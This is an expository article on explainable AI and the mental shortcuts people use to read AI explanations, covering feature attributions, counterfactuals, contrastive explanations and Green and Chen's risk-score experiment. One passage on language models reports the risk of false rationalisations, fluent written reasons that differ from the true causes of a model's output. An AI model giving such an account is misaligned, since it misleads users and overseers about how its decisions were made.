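# Cognitive science and explainable AI: which heuristics people use to interpret explanations

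## AI explanations and the mental shortcuts of the people who read them

Explainable AI research develops ways to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Cognitive science studies how people perceive, reason and decide, including how they take in reasons given by others. Engineers have attached explanations to AI systems since the 1970s, when the medical program MYCIN had a large explanation component (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*). Researchers began drawing on psychology much later. As recently as 2018, Miller objected in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuition of what a good explanation is.

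An AI explanation gives people information about why a model produced an output or how the model behaves. People need explanations because many modern models are black boxes. A neural network, for example, combines so many numbers that nobody can tell from them why it produced a particular output. Most explanation methods are therefore post-hoc, meaning that a second algorithm computes the explanation after the fact. Explanations can be local, covering a single output, or global, covering the model's overall behaviour.

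### One loan application and its explanations

Suppose an applicant wants to borrow $15,000 at 17% interest and repay it over 60 months, at about $373 a month. She earns $45,000 a year, rents her home and has a "Good" credit score. The applicant is fictional, but those seven facts are the inputs to a loan model that Green and Chen (2019) built for an experiment in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. The model predicts a 40% risk that she will default, and the lender rejects applicants whose risk is above 30%. A loan officer sees the predicted risk and two explanations on a screen.

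A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the model's output. LIME and SHAP are the two best-known methods for computing these numbers. For example, a model whose average prediction is 25% might predict 40% for a loan applicant. Her interest rate adds 12 points, the 60-month term adds 8, her credit score subtracts 5, and the other four inputs contribute roughly nothing. *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) distinguishes attribution from the simpler feature importance, which keeps only the scores that support the prediction. A feature importance chart for this applicant would show the interest rate and the term but omit her good credit score.

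The other explanation is a counterfactual, which describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. If the loan had run for 36 months instead of 60, the model would have predicted 30% and the lender would have approved the loan. This explanation is also contrastive, because it explains why the lender refused the loan rather than approving it.

The two explanations don't quite match. An officer who subtracts the 8 points for the long term gets 32%, still a refusal, while the counterfactual gives 30%. Both can be correct, because the attribution compares the applicant's 60-month term with the model's average prediction, while the counterfactual replaces that term with one specific alternative. Shortening the loan to 36 months at the same rate also raises the monthly payment to about $535. That payment is itself an input, and the officer cannot tell from the screen whether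 the algorithm adjusted it.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, call explanations of this sort leaky because a reader can interpret them correctly only by knowing some of the details they simplify away. The researchers interviewed nine people about a similar credit decision. Participants mostly read correctly what an explanation contained, but when they needed information it left out, they often made a plausible assumption without noticing and reasoned from it. Nine interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but they show that it happens easily with ordinary, well-designed charts.

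A case-based explanation would instead show the officer the past applicants whom the model treats as most similar to this one. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) classes this format as post-hoc. A local approximation is a simpler model, such as a short tree of yes/no questions, that imitates the black box for cases close to the applicant's. An individual conditional expectation curve plots how the applicant's predicted risk would change as one input, such as the interest rate, goes up or down. For images, the usual format is a saliency map, a feature attribution that highlights regions of the image. A doctor might see the part of an X-ray that most influenced a diagnosis.

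Language models can also give reasons in writing. Asked about the same application, a chatbot can give a verdict and then a fluent paragraph about the long term and the high rate. The paragraph resembles the explanations above, but the model generated it as more text, and no separate algorithm computed it from the model's workings. Eigner and Händler (2024), in *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making*, list false rationalisations that differ from the true reasons for the output as one of the risks of these systems.

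Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Martens and colleagues give a credit-scoring example in which the explanation cites "employment stability" although the model never uses it. The seven inputs above do not include employment either, so a sentence about this applicant's unstable job would be false as an account of the model, but a loan officer might well find it the most sensible reason on the screen.

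### Heuristics, biases and when a shortcut works

A loan officer with a stack of files is not going to reason through every detail of each AI explanation. People instead use heuristics, which are mental shortcuts that use part of the available information to reach a judgement with less effort. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard, and it often results from a heuristic. The choice of standard matters because an estimate that looks biased when compared with perfect accuracy may look reasonable if the standard accounts for the officer having had only ten seconds to make it.

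The second view is called bounded rationality, which means reasoning that is sensible given limited time, information and mental capacity. The economist Herbert Simon coined both this term and "satisficing", which is stopping at the first answer that seems good enough. An officer satisfices when they see the high interest rate, think "that explains it" and close the file.

Anchoring, one of two biases that recur in the literature on AI advice, is adjusting too little from a value or answer seen first. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) traces it to the effort that adjusting takes, because people tend to stop once they reach an estimate that seems plausible. An officer who would have guessed 20% alone, but who sees the model's 40% first, might come down only to 35%.

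Confirmation bias is giving too much weight to what one already believes. Rastogi and colleagues model it as excess weight on people's prior opinions when they evaluate evidence. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) places it earlier, when people seek information that validates their beliefs and avoid information that might not. A loan officer who dislikes long loans could discount the good credit score or stop reading before reaching it. The same paper describes an illusion of knowledge, in which people underestimate how much new information would change their understanding and so dismiss an explanation as redundant.

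The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who started this line of research, held that heuristics are generally useful. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on biases in language models, describes biases as emerging when people apply a heuristic outside the domain it suits.

Feature attributions make this easy to see. Rawshan and colleagues asked twenty undergraduates to think aloud while they worked out what a model had predicted. With an attribution chart in front of them, participants often looked only at the largest bars, and one went by which colour of bar there was more of. Now take the loan model and ask whether its prediction for an applicant lies above or below the 25% average. Adding up all the contributions always gives the right answer. The two shortcuts do so only sometimes:

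| Applicant | Contributions in points | Predicted risk | Largest bar only | Counting the bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant above | +12, +8, −5 | 40%, above average | above (right) | above (right) |
| A second applicant | −12, +5, +5, +5 | 28%, above average | below (wrong) | above (right) |
| A third applicant | +20, −5, −5 | 35%, above average | above (right) | below (wrong) |

An officer who reads only the largest bar saves a lot of time and misses almost nothing if one input usually dominates this model's predictions, but will regularly make errors if many small inputs usually determine the result. The students in the study seem to have sensed this, since they turned to the smaller bars when the total was close to zero.

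### Following a prediction, understanding a model, judging an explanation

The officer can do several things with the material on the screen, and researchers can easily make the mistake of measuring one of them and drawing conclusions about another.

Researchers measure how often people follow an AI's predictions by agreement, the share of cases in which a person's decision matches the AI's. High agreement is good or bad depending on how often the AI is right, so researchers also look for overreliance, which is following the AI when it is wrong. For example, if a model is right in 75 of 100 cases and a person agrees with it in 90, she followed at least 15 of its 25 errors, even if all 10 of her disagreements were justified. The ideal is calibrated reliance, which is following the AI more when it is more likely to be right. But a person can follow a prediction without looking at the explanation,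 so agreement alone is weak evidence about how people read explanations.

She can also try to understand the model. The usual test is forward simulation, in which a person predicts what the model will output for a given input. In the notation of Rawshan and colleagues, the model turns an input *x* into a prediction *ŷ*, and the person sees *x*, and perhaps an explanation *e*, and estimates *ŷ*. The closer the estimate is to the model's output, the better the person is taken to understand the model, even if the model is wrong about whether the borrower will default. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) considered such tasks promising for studying mental models, people's internal pictures of how a system works, provided that interviews follow the experiment.

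Forward simulation also has weaknesses. A participant who sees an attribution chart can add up the bars and get the answer without knowing how the model treats interest rates. Rawshan and colleagues addressed this by having participants predict each case before seeing the explanation and again afterward. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) points out that the task also forces people to study the AI, which they may not bother to do when they have their own decision to make.

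Finally, she can judge whether the explanation is any good. Researchers measure this with ratings, typically by asking how much she agrees, on a five-point scale, with statements about trust, satisfaction or helpfulness. Ratings are easy to collect and widely used in the field. They record how good the explanation seemed to the reader, which is close to plausibility. A reader who has filled a gap with a wrong assumption without noticing has no reason to rate the explanation lower.

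In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, people rated one type of explanation higher but performed better with another. Participants judged whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a given percentage, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. For half of the session, the AI's explanation was a set of photographs of similar plates, and for the other half it was a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. Participants trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they were better at catching the AI's errors with the photographs.

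In a separate online experiment, participants had to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own, and this time they trusted and preferred the photographs. The explanations in the two experiments differed only slightly, so the ratings seem to have depended heavily on what people were trying to do. This was one task, with a simulated AI and online workers, and catching errors is not quite the same as understanding a model. Still, the results show that a high rating does not prove that the reader has understood.

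### What nobody has settled

It is still an open question which mental shortcuts people use to interpret AI explanations, who uses them, for which explanation formats, and under what conditions.

People may use many shortcuts, such as reading only the largest bar in a chart or filling gaps with assumptions. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) proposes a more general one, that people reason about an AI as they do about other people, by projecting their own beliefs onto it. On this account, a loan officer who would worry about a long loan expects the model to treat it as a risk too, and interprets the chart accordingly.

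A reader's background in AI affects how they interpret an explanation. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes a case study in which people with and without such a background saw a robot whose explanations consisted only of numbers. Those with an AI background associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking, even when they could not fully understand them. Those without one took their own failure to understand the numbers as a sign that the robot must be intelligent. A rating scale alone could easily have failed to reveal this difference.

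The format of the explanation also matters, at least among the twenty students studied by Rawshan and colleagues. All of those who saw attributions ended up summing the bars, with varying precision, while those who saw feature importance split between three strategies. One was to go by the highest-ranked input and ignore the inputs' values, which is a poor method because an input's importance depends on its value. The obvious conditions to vary are time pressure, the stakes of the decision and whether the person has any need to look at the explanation.

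Progress is slow partly because the shortcuts are hard to tell apart. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) notes that one person may show several biases at once, which makes each difficult to isolate. The table above shows a simpler version of this problem: for the original applicant, the largest bar, the count and the full sum all lead to the same answer, so a researcher who watches someone get her case right can't tell how they did it. Only cases like the other two, where the shortcuts lead to different answers, can separate them, so an experimenter has to include such cases deliberately.

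Rastogi and colleagues built a mathematical model of biases in AI-assisted decisions and tested whether extra time weakens anchoring on the AI's prediction. Green and Chen ran a large experiment on how people use a risk score, with and without an explanation, when they estimate the risk posed by borrowers and by defendants awaiting trial. Mittelstadt and colleagues compared the explanations that AI researchers produce with what philosophers and psychologists know about the explanations people give each other, and argued that the field should make its explanations more like the human ones.

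## The case for modelling AI explanations on human ones

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers have given the word "explanation" a different meaning from its everyday one. In explainable AI it mostly refers to a small, readable model that imitates a large, unreadable one, whereas in ordinary life it is an answer one person gives to another's question. They argue that a small model of this kind helps specialists but can mislead someone whose loan application it concerns, and that the applicant would be better served by the sort of explanation people give each other. They ran no experiment and rely on an analysis of existing methods and Miller's survey of social science, so their case depends heavily on whether findings about how people explain things to each other also apply to how people read an algorithm's output.

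### Small models of a large one

A complete scientific explanation of an event would set out the whole causal chain and show why the event had to happen, while an everyday explanation covers only why some particular thing occurred. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that people who call for explainable AI want the everyday kind, such as roughly how a model works or why it turned down one applicant. They usually get an approximation instead, such as a weighted sum of the inputs. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) still describes approximation after the fact as the most popular approach in the field.

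Physicists also use approximations. Newton's equations are good enough for most engineering, but they break down at very large and very small scales, and satellite navigation would be too inaccurate without corrections from general relativity. Engineers can use the equations safely because they know where they stop working. A loan applicant looking at a chart doesn't know where it stops being accurate, and calling the chart an "explanation" implies that she can rely on it.

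The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished three kinds of analogy, which help describe what a model's user needs to know. Positive analogies are properties of the model that scientists know match the real thing, negative analogies are those they know don't match, and neutral analogies are those nobody has settled yet. Suppose an approximation of the loan model has the applicant's risk rising by 2 percentage points for every extra point of interest, starting from 40% at her rate of 17%. If someone has checked that it fits the loan model between 15% and 19%, that range is a positive analogy. The analogy is negative at 50% interest, where the approximation gives an impossible risk of 106%. Whether the same slope holds for an applicant with poor credit is neutral until somebody tests it.

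Knowing all this is better than having a single explanation, because the reader can check for herself what would happen at 18% or look for a change that would get the loan approved. Without this knowledge, she will probably treat the whole line as reliable. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that the field mostly avoids testing its approximations and mapping where they hold, and they call the value of these models to non-experts "highly questionable".

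Better approximations would not solve the problem, because simplicity, accuracy and domain (the range of cases the approximation covers) trade off against each other. A straight line is simple and accurate for small changes in the interest rate, but less accurate across all interest rates. Keeping the approximation accurate across all of them requires bends and extra terms that make it hard to read. The extreme case is the gradient, the slope at exactly one point. It is well defined, but its domain has size zero, and it can be unstable and a poor guide to any real change.

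Mittelstadt and colleagues adapt an example from Miller that a weighted sum has trouble representing. Someone hears that a creature has six legs and four wings and concludes that it is a bee. If it turns out to have three wings, it is still most likely a bee that has lost one. With two wings, it may be a fly. The effect of a missing wing therefore depends on how many are missing. Nobody would accept that the creature is a spider unless it had both eight legs and no wings, so the importance of each feature depends on the other, and no single number can express it.

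### One output, three sets of numbers

This dependence between features is enough to make attribution methods give different results, even for a simple model. For example, a model might output 1 ("send to a human reviewer") when a loan is both long and expensive, and 0 otherwise. For a loan that is both, the methods differ in how much of the output they attribute to its length.

One method removes one feature at a time. Removing either length or expense lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each gets a credit of 1. Another method starts from an empty input, a short cheap loan, and adds one feature at a time. Adding either length or expense alone leaves the output at 0, so each gets a credit of 0. Shapley averaging, the idea behind SHAP, considers every order in which the features could be added. Each feature adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so each gets the average, 0.5.

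Each set of credits amounts to a small model, which a reader could use to predict the output for other loans. None of them gets every loan right:

| How the credit is computed | Credit for each feature | Long and expensive | Only one of the two | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (The model's real output) | | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove one feature at a time | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 (wrong) |
| Shapley averaging | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 (wrong) | 0 |
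| Add one feature to an empty input | 0 | 0 (wrong) | 0 | 0 |

No weighted sum could do better than this. Two features give four combinations, but a weighted sum has only three numbers to adjust, one per feature and a constant. The loan model's seven inputs, if each were simply on or off, would give 128 combinations and only eight numbers to adjust. Someone therefore has to decide which combinations matter. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare how three well-known methods do this. DeepLift, a method for neural networks, fits only the changes closest to the original case, SHAP averages over every way of switching a feature on, and LIME uses all the combinations but weights them by their distance from the original. They say none of these choices is better than the others until the purpose is known.

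The choice of method also affects whether readers' shortcuts work. The students studied by Rawshan and colleagues who added up the bars would get the right total from the Shapley numbers, but with the first method they would get 2 when the output is 1. Readers who look for the largest bar will find a tie in the first two charts and no bars in the last.

Removing an input also requires a choice that is hidden from a doctor or loan officer, who sees only the finished explanation. The model cannot run on a loan application with no salary, so the algorithm substitutes another salary, and it is unclear which one it should use. If the algorithm replaces regions of an image with grey, regions that were already grey will appear to have no effect. If it blurs them instead, colour will appear not to matter, because blurring preserves colour and removes only texture. Martens and colleagues add that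 SHAP, in its usual approximate form, can identify different inputs as important when someone runs it twice on the same case with different random numbers.

### What a person asking "why?" wants to know

For an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues turn to Miller, who surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. AI researchers had hardly used this work. When Miller and two colleagues reviewed a reading list on explainable AI, they found no paper that used social science research on explanation.

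Miller's central finding is that people ask contrastive questions: they want to know why one thing (the "fact") happened rather than another (the "foil"). People often leave the foil unspoken, although the quality of an answer depends on it. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well. People tend to ask why when something surprises them, so the foil is often what they had expected, which for a rejected loan applicant is presumably getting the loan.

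Contrast also makes explaining easier. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that explaining why one thing happened rather than another requires only a difference between the two cases, whereas a complete explanation requires all the causes. For example, having six legs is enough to explain why a program labelled an image as a beetle rather than a spider, but not to explain the label in full, because bees and flies also have six legs. Mittelstadt and colleagues read Miller's evidence as showing that people have a psychological preference for contrast beyond the effort it saves.

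People also select one or two causes from a huge number and call them the explanation, and they rarely expect more from anyone else. Explanation software imitates this by listing the inputs with the largest weights. But a human explainer also considers what the listener already believes and wants to find out. An applicant who already knows that her interest rate is high learns little from a chart with the interest rate at the top. This is part of what Miller means by calling explanations social. The explainer adapts the explanation to the listener, who can object or ask again.

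Miller also reports that probabilities probably don't matter much to people, a finding that Mittelstadt and colleagues don't use in their argument. People find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying unless it comes with a cause. This is awkward for explainable AI, because a loan model outputs a probability based on statistical patterns it has learned. If Miller is right, an applicant who is told that 40% of borrowers like her default will feel that nobody has explained anything, even though the figure is true.

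Miller argues that most work in explainable AI provides only causal attribution, meaning that it extracts the causes of an output and displays them. Readers still have to build an explanation from those causes themselves, which he thinks is too much to expect of laypeople.

### Searching for the nearest approval

Counterfactual explanations fit this picture best, and Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend them. They had an interest in the matter, since the same three people had proposed one of the two methods they discuss. (The other finds the words whose removal from a web page would stop a classifier from labelling the page pornographic.) Their own method is a search for the smallest change that produces the desired output:

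min over *c*, max over *λ*, of *λ* (*f*(*c*) − *T*)² + *d*(*c*, *x*)

Here *x* is the real application, *c* is a candidate alternative, *f* is the model, *T* is the output the applicant wanted and *d* measures how far *c* is from *x*. The weight *λ* penalises candidates whose output differs from *T*. If *f*(*c*) differs from *T*, the maximisation can increase *λ*, and with it the total, without limit. The minimisation therefore excludes those candidates and selects the one closest to *x* from the rest.

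Suppose a lender approves an application when income minus debt, in thousands of dollars, is at least 25. The lender refuses an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, because the difference is only 20. Here *x* is (30, 10) and *T* is 25. Raising her income by 5, to (35, 10), or cutting her debt by 5, to (30, 5), would be just enough for approval. If distance is the total amount of change, both points are 5 away from *x*. So is any mixture of the two changes that just passes, such as 2 more in income and 3 less in debt.

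The formula therefore does not determine whether she was refused for "too little income" or "too much debt". A different measure of distance would break the tie, but whoever chose the measure would be deciding which reason she is given. With ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest point changes both by 2.5, at a distance of about 3.5, so the explanation would cite both. If the lender divides each change by how much that quantity typically varies among applicants, say 20 for income and 5 for debt, the income change counts as 0.25 and the debt change as 1, so the explanation would cite income. None of these measures takes into account that the applicant has savings she could use to pay off debt and no prospect of a raise.

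Counterfactuals avoid the trouble with approximations. It is exactly true of this model that an income of 35 would have got the applicant the loan, and nobody has to ask over what domain the statement holds. But the statement covers only one point, and Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that if that point is of no interest to her, she can conclude nothing useful from it. She could also wrongly take 35 to be the income the lender requires. If she then comes back next year with an income of 35 and a debt of 20, the lender will refuse her again. Experiments are needed to find out how often people make this kind of mistake.

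### Does every "why" come with a "rather than"?

The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubted that all causal explanations are contrastive, and held that traditional theories of explanation could deal with it even if they were. He therefore considered the turn towards contrast interesting but unnecessary. Mittelstadt and colleagues report his doubt without refuting it, but defend contrastive explanations on practical grounds. They argue that a contrastive explanation is simpler to generate than a complete account of the model because it concerns one case, and that Miller's review offers a good deal of evidence that people find such explanations useful.

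That reply seems sufficient for a refused applicant but weaker for other readers. Van Bouwel and Weber, two philosophers whom Miller cites, distinguish contrastive questions from plain-fact questions. People ask plain-fact questions out of curiosity about how something fits into the world, and answering them requires an unbroken causal chain. An auditor who wants to know how a lender's model treats debt is asking something closer to a plain-fact question, so a single counterfactual doesn't help her much.

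They also distinguish several contrasts. An applicant might ask why the lender refused her rather than approving her, why it refused her but approved her neighbour, or why it refused her this year but approved her last year. The search formula answers only the first question. The second requires a comparison with a real person, and the third requires one with her own past. So even if people want contrast, the explainer still has to find out which contrast, and Miller admits that this may be difficult or even infeasible when the person just asks "why?".

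### Whoever selects can also mislead

Human explanations leave most things out, and the explainer chooses what to omit. Mittelstadt and colleagues concede that this is dangerous. The explainer may want to be trusted while the recipient wants to understand, and an explainer with bad intentions can choose explanations that discourage people from contesting a decision. An explanation that cites a postcode sounds acceptable, even though a postcode can stand in for a legally protected characteristic.

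Miller writes that if the aim is to generate trust, persuading someone that a decision is correct could in some cases matter more than conveying its true cause. He means cases where the person would then act in some positive way. But a lender could reason in the same way. In the example with income and debt, both reasons are true, so a lender that also sells debt consolidation would have an obvious motive to cite the debt and could do so without lying.

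Martens and colleagues describe a worse case. An applicant learns that she would have got the loan with an income over $3,000, ten more years in her job and a loan $100,000 smaller. The lender deliberately withholds another counterfactual, that she would have got it if she were a man. The explanation she received is correct, so no test of its faithfulness to the model would reveal a fault. To detect the problem, someone would have to look at the explanations the lender withheld.

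As a remedy, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose making explanations more social, through a dialogue in which people can question the explanation and challenge the decision. People would also be told the limits of any approximation and why its domain was chosen. This would help people who suspect that something is missing, but it would do less for readers like those Xuan and colleagues interviewed, who often didn't notice the gaps they were filling in.

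### From giving explanations to reading them

Miller's findings are mainly about what people ask for, what they select when they explain something and which explanations they find good. People can do all of this and still misread a chart. Miller reports a result from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo that people consider explanations with fewer causes more believable. A designer who follows it will produce short explanations that readers accept. But readers are right to accept them only if the model relies on few inputs, and they tend to prefer short explanations even when it relies on many.

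Human selectivity also depends on cooperation. When a colleague mentions only one cause, the listener can usually assume that she left out the others because they don't matter here, since she knows roughly what the listener knows. An algorithm that prints the three largest weights doesn't take into account what the reader knows. Readers may still make the same assumption about its output, and if they do, the human-like format will have encouraged the mistake. This is speculation, but an experiment could test it.

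In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) start with how readers understand explanations, using folk concepts, the categories in which people ordinarily understand behaviour. They take these concepts from psychological work on how people explain human actions, and assume that readers will also apply them to AI, because people readily treat things that exhibit behaviour as having minds.

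They illustrate the concepts with a self-driving car that hits a wall. The car was doing 50 km/h in a 20 km/h zone because debris on its camera made it misread the speed sign, and then a hidden bump in the road made steering impossible. The car's reading of the sign as 50 km/h is an internal representation, which is how the actor takes the world to be. The debris and the sign are representation causes because they led to the misreading. The bump is an external cause because it contributed to the crash without affecting how the car read the sign. The last element is a contrast case, such as the same drive with a clean camera.

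According to Jacovi and colleagues, a reader needs all the relevant elements of an explanation and will supply any missing ones herself, often by imagining what she would have had in mind in the same position. They find that every common explanation method omits something. Suppose a model classifies the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive and a feature attribution highlights "Mexican". The highlight shows that the word had an influence, but not whether the model treated the word as a nationality or a type of food, or what it was compared with. One reader will expect "Best Indian" to change the result, another will expect "Best fish" to, and at least one of them may be wrong.

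A concept attribution, by contrast, names an abstraction the model has detected but doesn't show where the model detected it. For a photo of a cat, it might list whiskers. The reader will naturally assume that the model found them on the cat's face, when it may have mistaken long blades of grass for whiskers. Explanations that a model writes in ordinary language have the same weakness, and their wording may strengthen the impression that a mind produced them.

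Jacovi and colleagues give a more specific account of misreading than Miller or Mittelstadt and colleagues do, and they predict which mistake goes with which format. They based this prediction on reasoning about an imaginary reader and did not test it on real ones.

Their definition of success is more debatable. They count an explanation as successful if it leaves the reader with a coherent picture of the AI that nothing she later observes contradicts, after a reasonable amount of looking. Faithfulness helps but isn't required. They have a decent argument for this, since people can seldom prove each other's explanations correct and get by with ones that haven't failed yet. But a loan officer who believes the model penalises renters, when it actually penalises low incomes, could go for months without meeting a well-paid renter, and the explanation would count as successful until she met one.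 They propose interaction as the remedy, as Mittelstadt and colleagues did. The officer would try out cases until one contradicted her picture, and then receive another explanation.

### Do people prefer contrastive explanations from an AI?

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tested the idea on software agents that act on explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent has fetched its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. Asked why, it gives six reasons: it wanted kitchen coffee, it had a card, a staff card was available, a colleague with a coffee machine was out of her office, it preferred its own card to someone else's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. When the question is why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, it gives only two reasons, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. The method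 drops any reason that applies equally to the fact and the foil. Across 1,000 randomly generated agents, it made explanations significantly shorter.

The results with human participants were less clear. Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the contrastive answers, and some that these answers led to higher trust, more confidence that the system was correct and a stronger sense of having understood it. He was surprised to find no clear benefit from giving an explanation at all, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none. The last result counts against complete explanations, as Miller would expect. These agents are easy to explain, though, because their reasons are written in the program and don't have to be approximated.

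Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, got a less favourable result. They wrote scenarios about loans, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and film recommendations, and had laypeople rate six styles of explanation. One style listed all the causes, and two described people who had got the same result. The other three were contrastive. They compared the person with someone who got the opposite result, with her own past or with a hypothetical version of herself, which covers all the contrasts a refused applicant might have in mind. The contrastive styles were not generally the most preferred or the most understandable. What people valued depended on the situation, the mental effort involved and who they were.

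Participants rated decisions about imaginary people, and they might react differently to being refused a loan themselves. Still, given these results, the claim that people simply prefer contrastive explanations seems too strong. Both studies examined people's impressions of explanations, so neither can establish whether contrastive ones lead to fewer misreadings.

How satisfying an explanation seems may be a poor guide to its content. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), which uses Miller's findings as design guidelines, also refers to psychologist Ellen Langer's work on placebic explanations, which have the form of a reason but no real content. People notice when an explanation is missing, but an empty one may satisfy them unless something prompts them to look more closely. If readers treat AI explanations the same way, the form of a reason could be enough to satisfy them, and making explanations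 more human would make that form more convincing.

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a paper on detecting fake reviews, describes the resulting dilemma: some explanations match the model's inner causes but mean nothing to the reader, while others are useful and persuasive because human habits of explaining shaped them. It proposes grounding the content first and then adapting the wording to the reader, for instance with a language model. That should prevent invented reasons, but it wouldn't have helped the woman whose lender withheld the counterfactual about her sex, because the problem there was which accurate information the lender chose to give her.

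### The demand for more science

Some critics think the field should have moved toward scientific explanations instead. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that a scientific field should give people scientific explanations, at least when it tackles scientific problems, and names the deductive-nomological model as an example. In its classical form, this model explains an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. Miller reports that most researchers no longer accept deductive models as accounts of everyday explanation. The two positions are compatible if they concern different readers, since a climate scientist may well need a scientific explanation that a loan applicant has no use for.

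*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) criticises present methods more sharply. Mittelstadt and colleagues meant the comparison with scientific models as a criticism, but it is rather generous. A scientific theory has to fit the observations, and scientists revise or abandon it when it doesn't. Researchers in explainable AI generally don't require their simplified models to agree with the black box on every case already observed, or systematically repair them when they disagree. The paper proposes requiring both. A loan officer would then know that the simple model matches the real one on every past application, though not that it will match on the next.

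Readers can easily mistake even a perfectly faithful explanation of a model for an explanation of the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that in research, a reliable model predicts what happens and a faithful explanation shows what the model relies on, but neither shows that the world works the same way. In lending, Martens and colleagues distinguish why the system denied someone credit from why she is not creditworthy. The model may use the length of the loan as a proxy for something else, so an applicant who reads "60 months" as the reason she would default is mistaking a fact about the model for a fact about herself.

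## How people use a risk score, with and without an explanation

Green and Chen showed participants explanations and measured how well they predicted risk and how closely they followed the model. The researchers did not test what participants understood from the explanations. Besides the loan model, they built a model that predicts whether defendants awaiting trial will break the terms of their release.

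They call it "algorithm-in-the-loop" decision making when an algorithm advises and a person decides. American courts use risk scores in this way, and supporters often assume that a judge will notice when a score is wrong. Green and Chen propose three principles for people who work with such advice:

- Accuracy: people should predict better with the algorithm than without it.
- Reliability: people should judge their own performance and the algorithm's correctly, and rely on the algorithm more when it is more accurate.
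- Fairness: people should use the algorithm without bias by race, gender or other sensitive attributes.

### One score, six conditions

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. In March 2019, 1,156 of them estimated how likely defendants were to miss their court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Another group of 732 estimated how likely borrowers were to default. Each participant read 40 short profiles and answered on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The profiles described real past cases, so Green and Chen knew how each one had turned out.

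The models predicted risk only modestly well, about as well as those in real use. Given one defendant who broke the terms of release and one who didn't, the pretrial model rates the first as riskier about 66% of the time. The corresponding figure for the loan model is 71%. The pretrial model uses age, type of offence, prior arrests, prior convictions and past failures to appear in court. Participants also saw the defendant's race and gender, which the model does not use.

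Green and Chen assigned participants at random to six conditions:

- Baseline: the profile alone.
- Bare score: the profile and the model's prediction as a number.
- Default: the same, with the model's prediction already in the answer box.
- Update: an answer from the profile alone, then the model's prediction and a second answer.
- Explanation: the bare score, plus lists of the features that notably raised or lowered it.
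- Feedback: the bare score, and after each answer a notice of what had really happened.

The explanation was a feature attribution with the small contributions left out. Green and Chen hoped it would prevent double counting. A loan officer who sees a 40% risk, notices the high interest rate and raises her estimate to 50% has counted the rate twice, because the 40% already includes it. An explanation that lists the interest rate might stop her from making this mistake.

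Everyone received $2, plus up to $2 more for accuracy. The bonus followed the Brier score, which for a single prediction is

score = 1 − (*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the predicted probability, and *y* is 1 if the bad outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. This formula rewards honest answers. A participant who believes the risk is 30% and says so can expect 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 on average. If she says 0% instead, she can expect only 0.70.

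### Better than working alone, worse than the model

To compare conditions, Green and Chen calculate how much of the distance between unaided people and the model each condition covers:

gain = (*S*ₜ − *S*_B) / (*S*_R − *S*_B)

*S*ₜ is the average score in the condition, *S*_B is the average in Baseline and *S*_R is the model's average. In the pretrial task, unaided participants (Baseline) scored 0.750, those in Update scored 0.782 and the model scored 0.803. The gain for Update is therefore (0.782 − 0.750) / (0.803 − 0.750) = 0.032 / 0.053, or about 0.60. The gains below are calculated from unrounded scores, so they can differ slightly from gains calculated from rounded scores.

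| | Pretrial score | Pretrial gain | Loans score | Loans gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.750 | 0 | 0.757 | 0 |
| Feedback | 0.751 | 0.01 | 0.779 | 0.33 |
| Bare score | 0.774 | 0.46 | 0.802 | 0.68 |
| Update | 0.782 | 0.60 | 0.813 | 0.82 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 1 | 0.823 | 1 |

People did best in the Update condition in both tasks. Of the conditions with a score, Feedback had the worst results. Neither the Default nor the Explanation condition differed significantly from showing the score alone, so the explanation did not make people more accurate.

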